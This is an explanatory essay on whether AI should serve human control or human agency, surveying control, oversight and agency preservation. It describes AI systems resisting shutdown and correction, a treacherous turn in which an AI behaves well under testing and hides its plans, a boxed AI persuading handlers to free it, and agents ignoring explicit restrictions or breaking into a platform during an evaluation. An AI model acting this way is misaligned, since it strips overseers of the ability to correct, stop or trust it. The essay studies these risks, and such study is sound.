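# Human control or human agency as the goal for AI

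## What control and agency mean between people and AI

People who want artificial intelligence (AI) to serve humanity disagree about what to protect. Some put human control first, meaning people's power to direct an AI system, monitor it, and correct or stop it. Others put human agency first, meaning people's capacity to form their own aims and act on them effectively, alone or together. The two goals often require the same thing. Somebody who cannot switch off a dangerous machine has lost control of it, and may soon be unable to pursue any other aim. But people can also keep control while losing agency, as when a machine does exactly what its owner tells it but leaves the owner less able each year to decide or do anything without it.

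### Early history

Both worries are about as old as the electronic computer. *A new control problem?*, by the philosopher Nyholm (2022), quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to surpass human powers and, at some stage, "to take control". Turing had in mind Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), also mentioned Butler and described how what Turing expected could happen.

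Wiener (1960) pointed out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people can in theory criticize a machine that acts faster than they can follow, but their criticism may come after the damage is done. Operators also need to know when to stop the machine. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, who has working muscles but cannot stand up because the body sends no signals about where the limbs are. A factory owner who programs a bottle plant for maximum output may go bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that the plant should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener therefore warned that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt in time should be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

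*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) starts from what people want to get done. Licklider, a psychologist, had logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding data, converting it and plotting graphs. What he chose to attempt depended to an embarrassing extent on whether the clerical work was feasible, so a computer that took over the drudgery would widen his choice of problems. In the partnership he imagined, machines would do the routine work, while people would judge the results and, "at least in the early years", set the goals. He was willing to concede that machines would one day dominate thinking altogether. He had also noticed that in some large automated systems of his day, the remaining operators mostly did the jobs that nobody had managed to automate, and were there more to help the system than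 to be helped by it.

### Control and oversight

Control can be direct or indirect. In Nyholm's example, a driver who turns the steering wheel controls the car's direction directly, while someone with a willing chauffeur controls it indirectly, by asking. Control can also be more or less robust, which means that it holds across a wider or narrower range of conditions. A skilled driver keeps hold of the car in bad weather and when tired; a poor one may manage only in sunshine and wide awake. And control has several aspects, which a person can have in different amounts. Nyholm lists five:

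- the thing follows the person's values, wishes or instructions;
- the person understands it, in more or less detail;
- the person can monitor it;
- the person can intervene, with some degree of precision and ease;
- the person can change it, update it or stop it.

Somebody with all five in full measure, in every circumstance, would have as much control as anyone could have. With AI this is rare. People cannot fully trace the patterns inside a large neural network, and control that they have in the laboratory may not survive in the outside world. The aspects also tend to sit with different people: one team reads the logs, say, another can retrain the model, and the customer gives the instructions. So the question "is this system under human control?" seldom has a yes-or-no answer. Wiener's ataxic patient can intervene but cannot monitor. A user whose assistant carries out every request by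 unknown means gets obedience, and can perhaps switch the thing off, but understands very little of it. (Nyholm goes on to argue that full control is not always a good thing to want, which is a separate matter.)

Oversight differs from control, although writers and lawmakers often use the two words interchangeably. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for operational measures that people put in place before a system runs or apply while it is running. They use "oversight" for measures that belong to policy and governance, take place after the fact, or both. An engineer who caps a vehicle's speed before it leaves the depot is controlling it, while an investigator who reads its logs after a crash is overseeing it. Control aims to prevent a failure, whereas oversight often detects failures, repairs them, or gives somebody a reason to avoid the next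 one. When oversight does prevent harm, it works through control. For example, an alarm that flags odd behaviour helps only if someone can then step in.

Whether a person's role counts as oversight or control depends on where one draws the system's boundaries. In a factory, for example, a human inspector might reject bad parts at the end of an automated production line. The inspector oversees the line if the two are described as separate, but is part of how the system controls its output if they are described as one system. Manheim and Homewood want managers to state clearly how they supervise a system and for what purpose. They also warn against putting a "human in the loop" only to meet a formal requirement.

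Writers still use "human control" loosely. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) uses "human controllability" to mean the capacity to direct, oversee, intervene in and override what an AI system does, and extends it to regulators and audit trails. Separating control from oversight is more useful, with "human control" kept for the power to direct, intervene in and override a system. Human oversight is any arrangement for people to watch a system and review what it does, whether or not they can steer it in real time, so a government could hire a thousand reviewers without anyone having the power to stop the system.

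### Agency and autonomy

Philosophers use "agency" for something quite basic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and the standard conception explains action through intention. Pouring a glass of water is an action; slipping on the spilled water is not. (The entry allows that some beings incapable of intentional action may have agency too.)

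The ability to act intentionally is too little to be what anyone fears losing to AI, since even a prisoner pacing a cell has it. The prisoner lacks options that matter, and *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) gives a more helpful account of this. It defines personal autonomy as a person's effective capacity for self-government and divides it into two dimensions. *Authenticity* requires that a person's beliefs, values and reasons be their own, and not the product of manipulation or some other distorting influence. *Agency* requires the ability to act on one's beliefs and values, and therefore meaningful options to choose among.

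AI can damage a person's authenticity without damaging their agency, or the reverse. A recommendation system that exploits a user's weak spots undermines authenticity while leaving every option open. So does a menu of pre-selected choices if people gradually adapt their preferences to it. A racially biased algorithm that keeps a patient from getting health care takes away an opportunity without changing what the patient wants. Prunkl also counts a loss of competence as a threat to agency, because people who routinely hand over medical or financial decisions may lose the ability to make them. For authenticity, she draws on the philosopher John Christman's test of whether a person would feel alienated from a desire after reflecting on it critically. Applying this test requires asking users, since their behavior alone can't show whether they would feel that way.

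Prunkl's "agency" is narrower than human agency as a goal for AI, which includes both forming one's aims and acting on them. Both differ from the sense of agency, which is the feeling that one has caused an action or outcome. That feeling can be mistaken.

Agency also has a collective form. The entry on shared agency in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) starts from the difference between people who act together and people who each act on their own. A hospital's staff or a town can act together. A society's collective agency is its capacity to make consequential choices about its shared future, and many free individual choices do not automatically amount to collective agency.

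The "agency" of AI agents is a different property from human agency. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses a definition from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in which AI agents can take increasingly complex and impactful goal-directed actions, in many domains, with limited external control. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, break the idea into seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, estimating the value of each possible behaviour, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all of this more or less without outside control. By that measure, a robot vacuum cleaner and a sponge larva swimming towards light both have a little agency, though neither has values to reflect on. The goals of today's AI agents mostly come from the people who operate them.

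The last capacity on that list is machine autonomy, or how far engineers design a system to operate without human involvement. It has almost nothing to do with self-government in Prunkl's sense. When somebody promises "more agency", it therefore matters whose agency they mean, because giving a machine more can either increase or reduce the agency of the person it serves.

### The passenger in a driverless taxi

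Chai and Railton use the driverless taxi to show why machine autonomy is hard to avoid. The service would be useless to the general public if riders had to specify every action, and no car can consult a human before a split-second swerve. So the passenger names a destination and the car works out the rest, which leaves humans with less control.

By almost every measure on Nyholm's list, a passenger in a self-driving car has less control than someone driving an ordinary car. The passenger can perhaps change the destination or press a stop button, but doesn't steer or brake, and may have no idea why the car turned left. The passenger still has indirect control, like a person with a chauffeur, because the car goes where the passenger wants. Agency can increase even as control over the driving decreases. Someone who is blind or has been drinking can now cross town alone, and anybody can read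 on the way.

That verdict depends on the details. Suppose the passenger cannot choose the route. This doesn't matter for most trips, since the aim is to arrive, but it does matter if the passenger wanted to take the road along the river. If the operator sends the car past shops that pay for the detour, this may also harm the passenger's authenticity, because somebody is now trying to influence what the passenger wants. Prunkl uses the driverless car to make a related policy point, that giving a passenger authority over most of the car's functions takes entirely different measures from protecting people from manipulation.

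Now suppose that the passenger can choose the route but cannot refuse the service, because the buses have gone and the town has closed its centre to private cars. The passenger can still pick the destination and end the ride at any moment, so control over this particular taxi may be excellent. But the passenger has lost a meaningful option, and the operator has gained power over the passenger through its prices, the streets it serves and the people it agrees to carry. A better stop button would not restore that option or reduce that power. The decision whether to keep the buses belongs to the town, so it is a matter of collective agency.

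Or suppose the passenger used to drive and no longer can. Nobody would notice the loss on an ordinary day, but when the network fails or the operator stops serving the town, the passenger has fewer ways to get around than before. This is a loss of robustness in the person's ability to travel, not in control of a car. How much it matters depends on the alternatives and on the person. Most people cannot ride a horse and do not feel less free because of it, and someone who could never drive has lost nothing and gained a good deal.

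### Control as setting and getting goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) begins by pointing out that the literature on losing control of AI seldom defines control. Writers who do describe loss of control usually mean that people can no longer constrain or oversee the AI system. Chin and colleagues instead define being in control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, provided that the goals are plausible and would not come about anyway. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and a lottery winner who did not cheat was not in control of winning, because they could not have won reliably. Power over a system may also not be enough to achieve a goal, just as a farmer with a good harvest will go hungry if he cannot cook.

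They name four requirements for control. The controller, whether a person, a company or a country, must be able to set and reset goals. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It needs enough capacity to respond to the range of situations it faces, which cyberneticists call requisite variety. And the goals of its parts must fit the goals of the whole. On this view, control always belongs to a particular controller at a particular level. A parcel company sets the route while its driver controls the truck, and a shepherd controls the flock without commanding each sheep. Even humanity is sometimes in control, as when it sensed that the ozone layer was thinning, decided to ban the chemicals responsible, and carried out the ban.

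On this account, people can lose control to AI without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of Klarna, a payments company whose AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. Klarna shrank its workforce, but service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company started hiring people again. Klarna could presumably have switched the assistant off, so it largely kept control in Nyholm's sense, but it still lost some of its capacity to serve customers as it wanted.

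This definition is nearly the same as that of human agency, the capacity to form one's own aims and act effectively on them. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) also links the two by making human agency the fundamental principle of meaningful human control, a standard under which a system responds to relevant human reasons and its outcomes trace back to a responsible person. Much of the dispute is therefore about wording. Two people can agree that Klarna cut too deep and differ only in whether they call the damage a loss of control or a loss of agency.

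Chin and colleagues accept that, under their wide definition, people lose control all the time, for instance when they miss trains. The definition therefore covers both a system that resists shutdown and a badly judged staffing cut, which call for very different responses. It is clearer to keep "control" for power over AI systems and "agency" for what people can decide and do.

Some disagreements remain even when the terms are clear. One is about whether a goal is a person's own. Someone who achieves a goal that a chatbot talked them into has still set a goal and achieved it. Chin and colleagues do treat some AI-induced changes of goal as losses of control, but their definition, unlike Prunkl's account of autonomy, contains no test of authenticity. Another disagreement is about whose goals count. A government can use AI to achieve its goals more reliably while its citizens achieve theirs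 less reliably. Chin and colleagues add that one party's loss of control is not always another's gain, since a single failure can make many companies lose control at once if they depend on the same few AI providers.

People also disagree about the level at which humans need to keep control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that, as automation spreads, meaningful agency may depend less on approving each action than on keeping authority over objectives, operating limits and the procedures for intervening. People who think that judgement about large questions declines without practice on small ones will doubt that this authority is enough.

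The largest disagreement is over how far power over AI systems protects people's ability to run their own lives, and whether that ability could survive without that power. Chin and colleagues concentrate on strengthening the human institutions that people rely on, and do not require humans to control AI systems directly. But they concede that if an AI system could completely undermine human oversight, no amount of control over those institutions would preserve people's ability to achieve their goals.

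## The case for human control as the goal

Chin and colleagues' concession, that strong institutions would not save people from an AI system able to undermine all oversight, is close to where advocates of human control begin. Their argument is short:

1. Nobody can yet verify that a highly capable AI system has good aims.
2. Such a system could do some kinds of harm that nobody could reverse.
3. So people should keep the power to correct the system and stop it, at least until they can verify its aims.

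The power to intervene in an AI system matters so much because people can't check its aims as reliably as engineers check the load on a bridge, and they can't reverse every error it makes. A reliable check would let them fix bad aims before switching the system on. If every error were reversible, they could let the system run, see what went wrong and try again, as people do with most software.

The argument also assumes that people will mostly use this power well. A person who stops a surgical robot during an operation may kill the patient. Advocates can reply that people can usually restart a machine they stopped by mistake, but may never recover from failing to stop one. Restarting is usually possible with most software, but not with an aircraft in flight. Stopping AI systems is already a practical concern. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into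 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Bostrom on machines that resist correction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave some of the best-known reasons for accepting the two premises. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he defends the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means only skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could therefore be brilliant and care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Because the thesis is about what is possible, it cannot show that bad aims are likely, but it means that nobody can infer good aims from intelligence alone.

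Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An agent with a goal for the future has a reason to resist being switched off, even if it places no value on its own survival, because it can do nothing for the goal once it is gone. It also has a reason to resist correction that would change its final goals, since a version of itself with new goals would no longer pursue the present ones. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent changing its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

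Testing may not reveal which kind of machine people have built. Bostrom (2014) describes a "treacherous turn" in his book *Superintelligence*. An AI with the final goal of pleasing its sponsor works out that it would do best by turning the sponsor into a grinning idiot. If it is already too powerful to stop, it goes ahead. If not, it may hide the plan and behave well until nobody can resist. Good behaviour in tests is then weak evidence, because a well-meaning machine and a patient, ill-meaning one would both produce it. (This applies only to systems that can understand their situation and plan that far ahead. For simpler ones, good behaviour in tests tells people a good deal.)

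Bostrom (2003) had already made the case about irreversible harm in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He thought that the first superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, might be able to defeat any attempt to stop it. Even on an isolated computer with only a text interface, it might persuade its handlers to let it out. He cites an experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky as preliminary evidence, but a human played the machine, so it mainly shows that people can persuade other people. Bostrom adds that an irreversible loss might not look like a disaster. It could be a "false utopia" that seems desirable today but in which people have permanently lost things essential to human flourishing.

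All this does not obviously support keeping control of a machine once it is running. If nobody can stop a superintelligence, a stop button is of little use. In 2003 Bostrom therefore put most weight on giving the machine a friendly top goal from the start, which it would have reason to keep. He favoured building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, partly because it could help against other dangers. He sounded more cautious when *Superintelligence* came out, saying in Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* that a sane and coordinated humanity would postpone superintelligence until it had worked out how to build one safely.

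Reason's review *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* describes two broad kinds of protection that Bostrom's book discusses: limiting what the machine can do, for instance by confining it to a "box", and choosing what it wants. Because the machine would resist later changes to its goals, people might get only one chance to choose them. So Bostrom's argument supports human control over whether and how to build a superintelligence more than it supports relying on control afterwards.

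### Russell on machines that are unsure what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell is more hopeful that a running machine could accept correction. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes the problem as one of retaining power, "forever, over entities that are far more powerful than ourselves". He blames what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine optimizes a fixed objective that people give it. This works for the game of Go, where people can state the objective completely. In the real world they will almost always leave something out, and a capable machine may act in advance to prevent interference. Slides from one of his talks, posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), give the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. The robot has an incentive to disable its own off switch, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

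Russell would instead have machines pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. The machine would learn about them from what people choose, ask for, permit and leave alone. Russell models this as an *assistance game*, in which a human knows how valuable each outcome is and a robot has to maximize that value without knowing what it is. If the human reaches for the off switch, the robot learns that it was probably about to do something the human does not want. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues analysed this situation in a 2017 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*.

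A small calculation shows why such a robot might leave the switch alone. Suppose it is considering an action that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to the human and a 40% chance of costing 10 points. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits and lets the human decide, and the human knows whether the action is good, then the good action goes ahead and the bad one does not. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. More generally, if U is the unknown value of the action and E is the average over the robot's uncertainty,

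E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The expected value of letting a well-informed human decide is at least as high as that of the best the robot can do alone, so the robot never expects to lose by deferring.

But humans make mistakes. If the human judges wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth only 6 − 10*e* points, so the robot does better to ignore a human who is wrong more than 40% of the time, which few people are. If the robot has learned enough to be 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.8 points and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10*e*, so it should ignore anyone who is wrong more than 1% of the time. In this example, the robot has a reason to defer only while the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. That reason weakens as the robot gets better at learning what people want. This may be fine if the robot really is right 99% of the time, but very bad if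 it is overconfident.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives two more reasons why an AI agent might not defer. It might not value learning, and so have no reason to wait for the information in a human's decision. Even an agent that values learning might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. Russell acknowledges a version of the second difficulty. A machine that assumed people always act rationally might watch someone lose at chess and conclude that the player wanted to lose. People's preferences also change, and a machine might gradually mould them to be easier to satisfy.

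Russell's approach would remove one reason for a machine to resist being switched off, which is an improvement over giving it a fixed goal. But somebody would still have to verify that the machine is uncertain about the right things and learns in the right way.

### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

Another group of writers, who began with autonomous weapons, asks what makes a person's control of a machine meaningful. According to *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and within a year it was a central theme of United Nations talks. Diplomats agreed on the phrase more easily than on its meaning.

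In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, adapted from a philosophical account of when people control their own actions. The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons, both in situations that arose and in those that could have arisen. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, so it was not tracking the animals.

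The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Philosophers apply the same idea to drunk drivers, who may be unable to control the car but are responsible because they chose to drink.

Both conditions apply to the driverless taxi of the previous section. To meet the tracking condition, the taxi should obey all the traffic rules that public authorities set and some of the unwritten conventions of the road. It doesn't have to follow the passenger's own interpretation of them, so a taxi that refuses to speed for a late passenger can be under meaningful human control. The taxi must also get the facts right. In 2016 a driver died because a car in autonomous mode classified a white truck as a piece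 of sky. Engineers can make tracking easier by changing the road. A taxi that can't deal safely with cyclists might still meet the condition if it runs only in separate lanes.

Suppose the taxi's engineers know it is unreliable in fog but assume the fleet manager will keep it in the garage on foggy days. The manager accepts responsibility for the fleet but believes the taxi can handle fog. The taxi then fails the tracing condition because nobody both understands its limits and feels responsible for its behaviour, and better training for the manager would help more than another button. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar case with programmers and military commanders.

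On this account, nobody has to watch the taxi as it drives. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is present but has little control, though how well human overseers do in practice is an empirical matter. Meaningful control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack meets both conditions and is clearly to blame.

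*Human-controllable AI*, which restated the idea in December 2025, is stricter. It makes "human controllability" a prerequisite for future AI systems, so engineers would have to develop the means of control alongside the system's intelligence. It also gives AI less authority as the risk rises. AI could handle basic customer support alone and propose content moderation decisions under human supervision, but with surgical robots and autonomous weapons it could only assist while humans made the final decision. Those decisions would have to take effect, so if a doctor rejects an AI diagnosis, the system must let the doctor change it and then use the corrected version. Taken literally, the rule for high-risk work is hard to reconcile with driverless taxis, since no human can approve each swerve. The 2018 conditions are easier to apply there because they let people exercise control in advance,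 through the rules, the road and the choice of where to run the service.

### Why a well-behaved system may still need a stop button

Li, Feng and Sun (2026) argue in *Position* that alignment and controllability are different properties, so training AI systems to behave well doesn't make control unnecessary as a separate goal. They use "alignment" to mean training a system to follow human preferences, safety policies and norms, which is broader than intent alignment (trying to do what the user or operator intends). A system is controllable if people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or restrict it while it runs, and it remains useful when they don't intervene. A system that is "safe in expectation", meaning it behaves well on average, might still fail to yield when somebody needs it to.

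A system that acts well in 99.9% of its tasks will act badly a thousand times in a million tasks, and better training might reduce that to a hundred. If one of the hundred would wipe a hospital's records, the hospital needs a way to stop that action. People may also need to halt a system that is behaving well given its data, for example because they have just learned that the data are false. But a system that is easy to stop can still be badly aligned, and it will then do the wrong thing until somebody notices.

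Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 agents on 900 high-risk tasks, each with an explicit restriction. The agents kept working towards the forbidden result in 63% of cases, and in 58 or 59% when the researchers added safeguards. They often acknowledged the restriction and carried on. This fits the claim that an AI can have one of the two properties without the other, but does not isolate it, because the researchers generated the tasks with techniques for tricking models into harmful behaviour. Many failures may therefore just be poor alignment. Interrupting agents in the middle of harmless work and counting how many stop would be a better test.

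Russell distinguishes control from alignment less sharply, since the machine in an assistance game defers to people because it is trying to do what they want. Li and colleagues want people's authority to hold even when training has gone wrong. They seem right to want protection that does not depend on a capable system's aims, since nobody can verify those aims. But outside controls might also fail against a capable enough system with bad aims, and Li and colleagues accept that alignment remains necessary.

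### Aguirre's proposal to keep AI a tool

Another response is to avoid building systems that people could not control. Anthony Aguirre proposed this in *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. Its executive summary distinguishes three properties of AI: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre objects to combining high levels of all three in a system that matches or exceeds top human ability. He would allow "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of them, such as a superhuman program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, or a general assistant that works only under close supervision. He thinks such tools could transform medicine, science and education.

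To prevent the dangerous combination, Aguirre wants governments to track the computing power used to train and run AI systems and to set hard caps on both uses. Developers who combined all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Developers would also have to provide extensive guarantees that the most capable systems were safe and controllable before building or deploying them. He considers this enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialized chips. He accepts that humanity might later decide to build more independent systems, but thinks it should do so deliberately, once it has the scientific knowledge and institutions to do it safely.

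Aguirre warns about misaligned machines, but he also expects that, even if AI systems reliably did what people wanted, a few giant companies would absorb much of the economy and states would race each other for military advantage. He also calls superhuman general AI inherently uncontrollable because people could neither understand nor predict it, but unpredictability alone does not make a system uncontrollable. Nobody can predict the moves of a strong chess program, but anyone can shut it down. Unpredictability becomes dangerous when a system has both a reason and the means to stop people from intervening, so Aguirre also needs something like Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals.

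The proposal could also mean giving up very large economic gains. Russell estimates that using general-purpose AI to give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living would be worth about $13.5 quadrillion in today's money. He imagines everyone having an organization of software agents and robots at their disposal. Aguirre's tools might deliver much of this, but it is unclear how much they could do under close supervision.

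### Does more power for AI mean less for people?

Aguirre writes that artificial general intelligence would absorb power rather than grant it. Bales (2024) shows in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that humans don't necessarily lose power when machines gain it, though many people naturally assume they must. The word "power" has two meanings. *Power over* somebody is the ability to get them to do things they would not otherwise do, while *power to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things. A researcher who cures cancer can do more because she is wealthier, and her patients can do more because they are healthy. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about power *to*, since money and technology help with almost any goal. Further premises are needed to conclude that humans will lose power.

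Bales separates three ways in which people might lose it:

- *domination*, where AI systems hold illegitimate power over people;
- *incapacitation*, where people can no longer build flourishing lives, for instance because they cannot get food or shelter;
- *disenfranchisement*, where humans no longer influence the course of civilization.

Human agency and human control can occur separately. If AI systems built a civilization across the galaxy and left the Earth to humans, people might live well but have no say in most of what happened.

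AI systems might dominate people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that this requires a "Goldilocks zone", in which the systems are strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to need or fear them. Force would also have to work better than trade, which is far from certain, because people could fight back with the help of other AI systems.

The systems could also harm people without a Goldilocks zone, just by taking resources. This would more plausibly require some AI systems to have unlimited goals. A trading system that aims to make as much money as possible, forever, is more worrying than one that advises on a single trade in the next minute. Bales concludes that the case for expecting radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems become vastly more capable than people and pursue unlimited goals, but he finds the arguments that this will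 happen speculative.

So AI can gain power without people losing any. The argument for control still holds, because it requires only a serious risk of loss, but how serious the risk must be depends on how burdensome the control is. A reliable way to halt a hospital's software imposes little burden and is worth having even if the danger is small. A worldwide cap on computing power is far more burdensome, so its supporters need to show that more of the claims Bales lists are likely to be true. They can also appeal to risks he mentions but sets aside. A group of humans might use AI to seize power over everyone else, or AI might make the world too complex for people to understand and shape.

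### Can people keep control of more capable systems?

A thought experiment on the Oxford University Press blog gives every human an off switch at the back of the neck. The other great apes would probably still not stand a much better chance against humans, who would expect them to reach for it. But apes did not design humans or choose humans' goals, and had no friendly humans to help them. People will have some of these advantages over AI. Bales notes that even AI systems that are less sophisticated could narrow the gap between people and more advanced AI if they were under human control, although people would have to know that they could trust those systems.

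*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the problem as a gap between two quantities, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). The first is what AI systems can do at time *t*, and the second is the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to understand, restrict and interrupt them. There is no agreed way to measure either quantity, and the paper warns that controls may remain adequate while the gap widens, or already be inadequate while it stays the same. Still, the formula shows that a controller does not have to be cleverer than the system. A company's board can control engineers who know far more than its members do, because it decides what they have access to and can hire other engineers to check their work. It is unknown how well this would carry over to machines that are better than people at nearly everything.

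Russell's word "forever" makes the task much harder. If people had a 1% chance each year of permanently losing control, they would have about a 37% chance of still having it after a century. They would need to keep reducing the risk, or learn to verify the aims of AI systems well enough that losing control would no longer be a disaster. Everyone who builds such systems would also have to be careful. Russell is less optimistic about enforcement than about design, because someone could remove the safety features, and the world has not stopped malware. Control looks more achievable as protection during a dangerous period than as a permanent arrangement.

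### Control as an end or as a means to agency

Whether control should be permanent also depends on why people want it. Some value it for its own sake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an objection, raised by the Holy See, that it is wrong in principle to let a machine, however advanced, control the life and death of a human being. Someone who believes this would still object to autonomous weapons even if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

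Others want control because of what it protects. In a section called "Control Is Not the Final Objective", *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets the aim of beneficial and acceptably safe interaction with AI, without constant micromanagement. Control is essential to this aim because it lets people examine, restrict and change what they have delegated. The paper also counts it as a catastrophe if humans survive, and even prosper, but permanently lose their influence over civilization's future. To prevent this, it recommends that people keep their expertise, independent infrastructure, workable alternatives to AI and the right to contest decisions. Alternatives matter because a town that cannot function without its AI system gains little from the right to switch it off.

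If somebody eventually proves that an AI system has good aims, people who value control for its own sake would still keep it, while those who value it as a means could give some of it up, as long as people could still shape their own lives. A position in between rests on two thinkers Bales cites. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that the ability to control others can amount to domination even if nobody uses it. Robert Sparrow applies this idea to AI and argues that a friendly AI would still be our master. If they are right, having some power to check AI systems is part of being free, and it would remain valuable even if the systems never did anything wrong.

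Treating control as a means also allows that people could keep it and still lose what it was meant to protect. Russell imagines a race of "lotus eaters" who grow weaker as machines take over managing civilization. Well-designed machines might offer to stand back and make people exert themselves, but Russell fears that people would find this tiring and use their control to ask for slightly more helpful machines.

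## The case for human agency as the goal

Russell's lotus eaters grow weaker without losing their power over the machines. People who make human agency the goal think this could happen even with obedient and honest AI, so they want to protect people's ability to act as well as their power over machines. Some have in mind one person with an assistant, while others have in mind economies and states, which people could lose control of without anybody choosing that outcome.

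### How an honest, obedient system can weaken its user

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2024; preprint 2023) made the argument about individuals in *Intent-aligned AI Systems Must Optimize for Agency Preservation*. They consider an AI system that never deceives its users and only acts or advises in ways that users would judge consistent with their own intentions and goals. They think this is insufficient, though many people would call such a system well aligned, because the system can change what its users intend.

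Suppose a baker asks an assistant what to bake tomorrow. It answers, truthfully, that almond croissants sold best last month. She bakes more of them, they sell well, and the next answer is croissants again. A year later she has dropped the rye bread that she opened the shop to make, and she says croissants are what she wants to bake. That may be true, since people's tastes change. But the advice has partly shaped her intention, so a match between the two is no longer good evidence that the advice serves her.

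Mitelut and colleagues also produced agency loss in simple simulated environments, where programs used temporal-difference learning to recommend actions. These programs kept revising their estimates of how good each action was, using the reward they received and the reward they predicted would come next. Such simulations show that agency loss is possible, but not how often it happens to people who use real assistants.

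Mitelut and colleagues doubt that the baker would notice, because they think people lack biological and psychological mechanisms that protect them from losing agency. Forgetting how to read a map, unlike burning a hand, causes no immediate pain. The sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens, is also easy to fool. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, two people jointly used one computer mouse to move a cursor over a picture of small objects. One of them secretly worked for the experimenters and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. Participants felt more strongly that they had meant to stop there if they heard the word "swan" a few seconds before the stop than if they heard it half a minute before or just afterwards.

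That mistake concerns one small movement, and missing the loss of a skill over several years would be a much larger one. The baker's friends or accountant might notice such a loss. Still, the experiment shows that someone can feel in charge of an outcome that another person arranged, so asking users whether they feel in control is a weak test of whether they are.

If a system can shape intentions, and people can't reliably feel their agency shrinking, a truthful system that does what people intend may leave them less able to form and pursue their own aims, and they may approve of every step. A ban on deception would not prevent this, because a system can influence people by choosing which true things to mention. Asking people to judge the results would not be enough either. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, a forum summary of the preprint, quotes the AI researcher Evan Hubinger's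 definition of an "impact aligned" agent as one that takes no actions "that we would judge to be bad". An agent that has already influenced the judges can pass that test while doing harm.

The argument shows that intent alignment doesn't guarantee the protection of agency, which seems reason enough to want a second standard. The summary goes further and claims that developers who keep humans in the loop without protecting agency will "necessarily" create systems that optimize for its loss. That is too strong, because a student who asks for help in learning to solve equations unaided gains agency from a tutor that does exactly what the student intends.

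### A definition of agency preservation

Mitelut and colleagues' second standard is agency preservation, and they define it formally in terms of the future. The AI system has to evaluate explicitly what an interaction will do to a person's agency later on. It isn't enough for the person to be satisfied now. In simplified notation, which is not theirs, let A(*t* | *a*) be the person's expected capacity at a later time *t* to choose goals and achieve them if the system takes action *a*, and let *a*₀ stand for leaving the person alone. The action preserves agency if

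A(*t* | *a*) ≥ A(*t* | *a*₀) for every later time *t* that matters.

This condition depends only on what the baker could do. She would keep her agency even if she baked nothing but croissants for the rest of her life, provided that she could still make rye bread, and find customers for it, if she wanted to. The choice of *a*₀ also matters, because a comparison with her agency today would count losses that come with age against the system. Comparing two possible futures avoids this, but it requires estimating a future that never happens.

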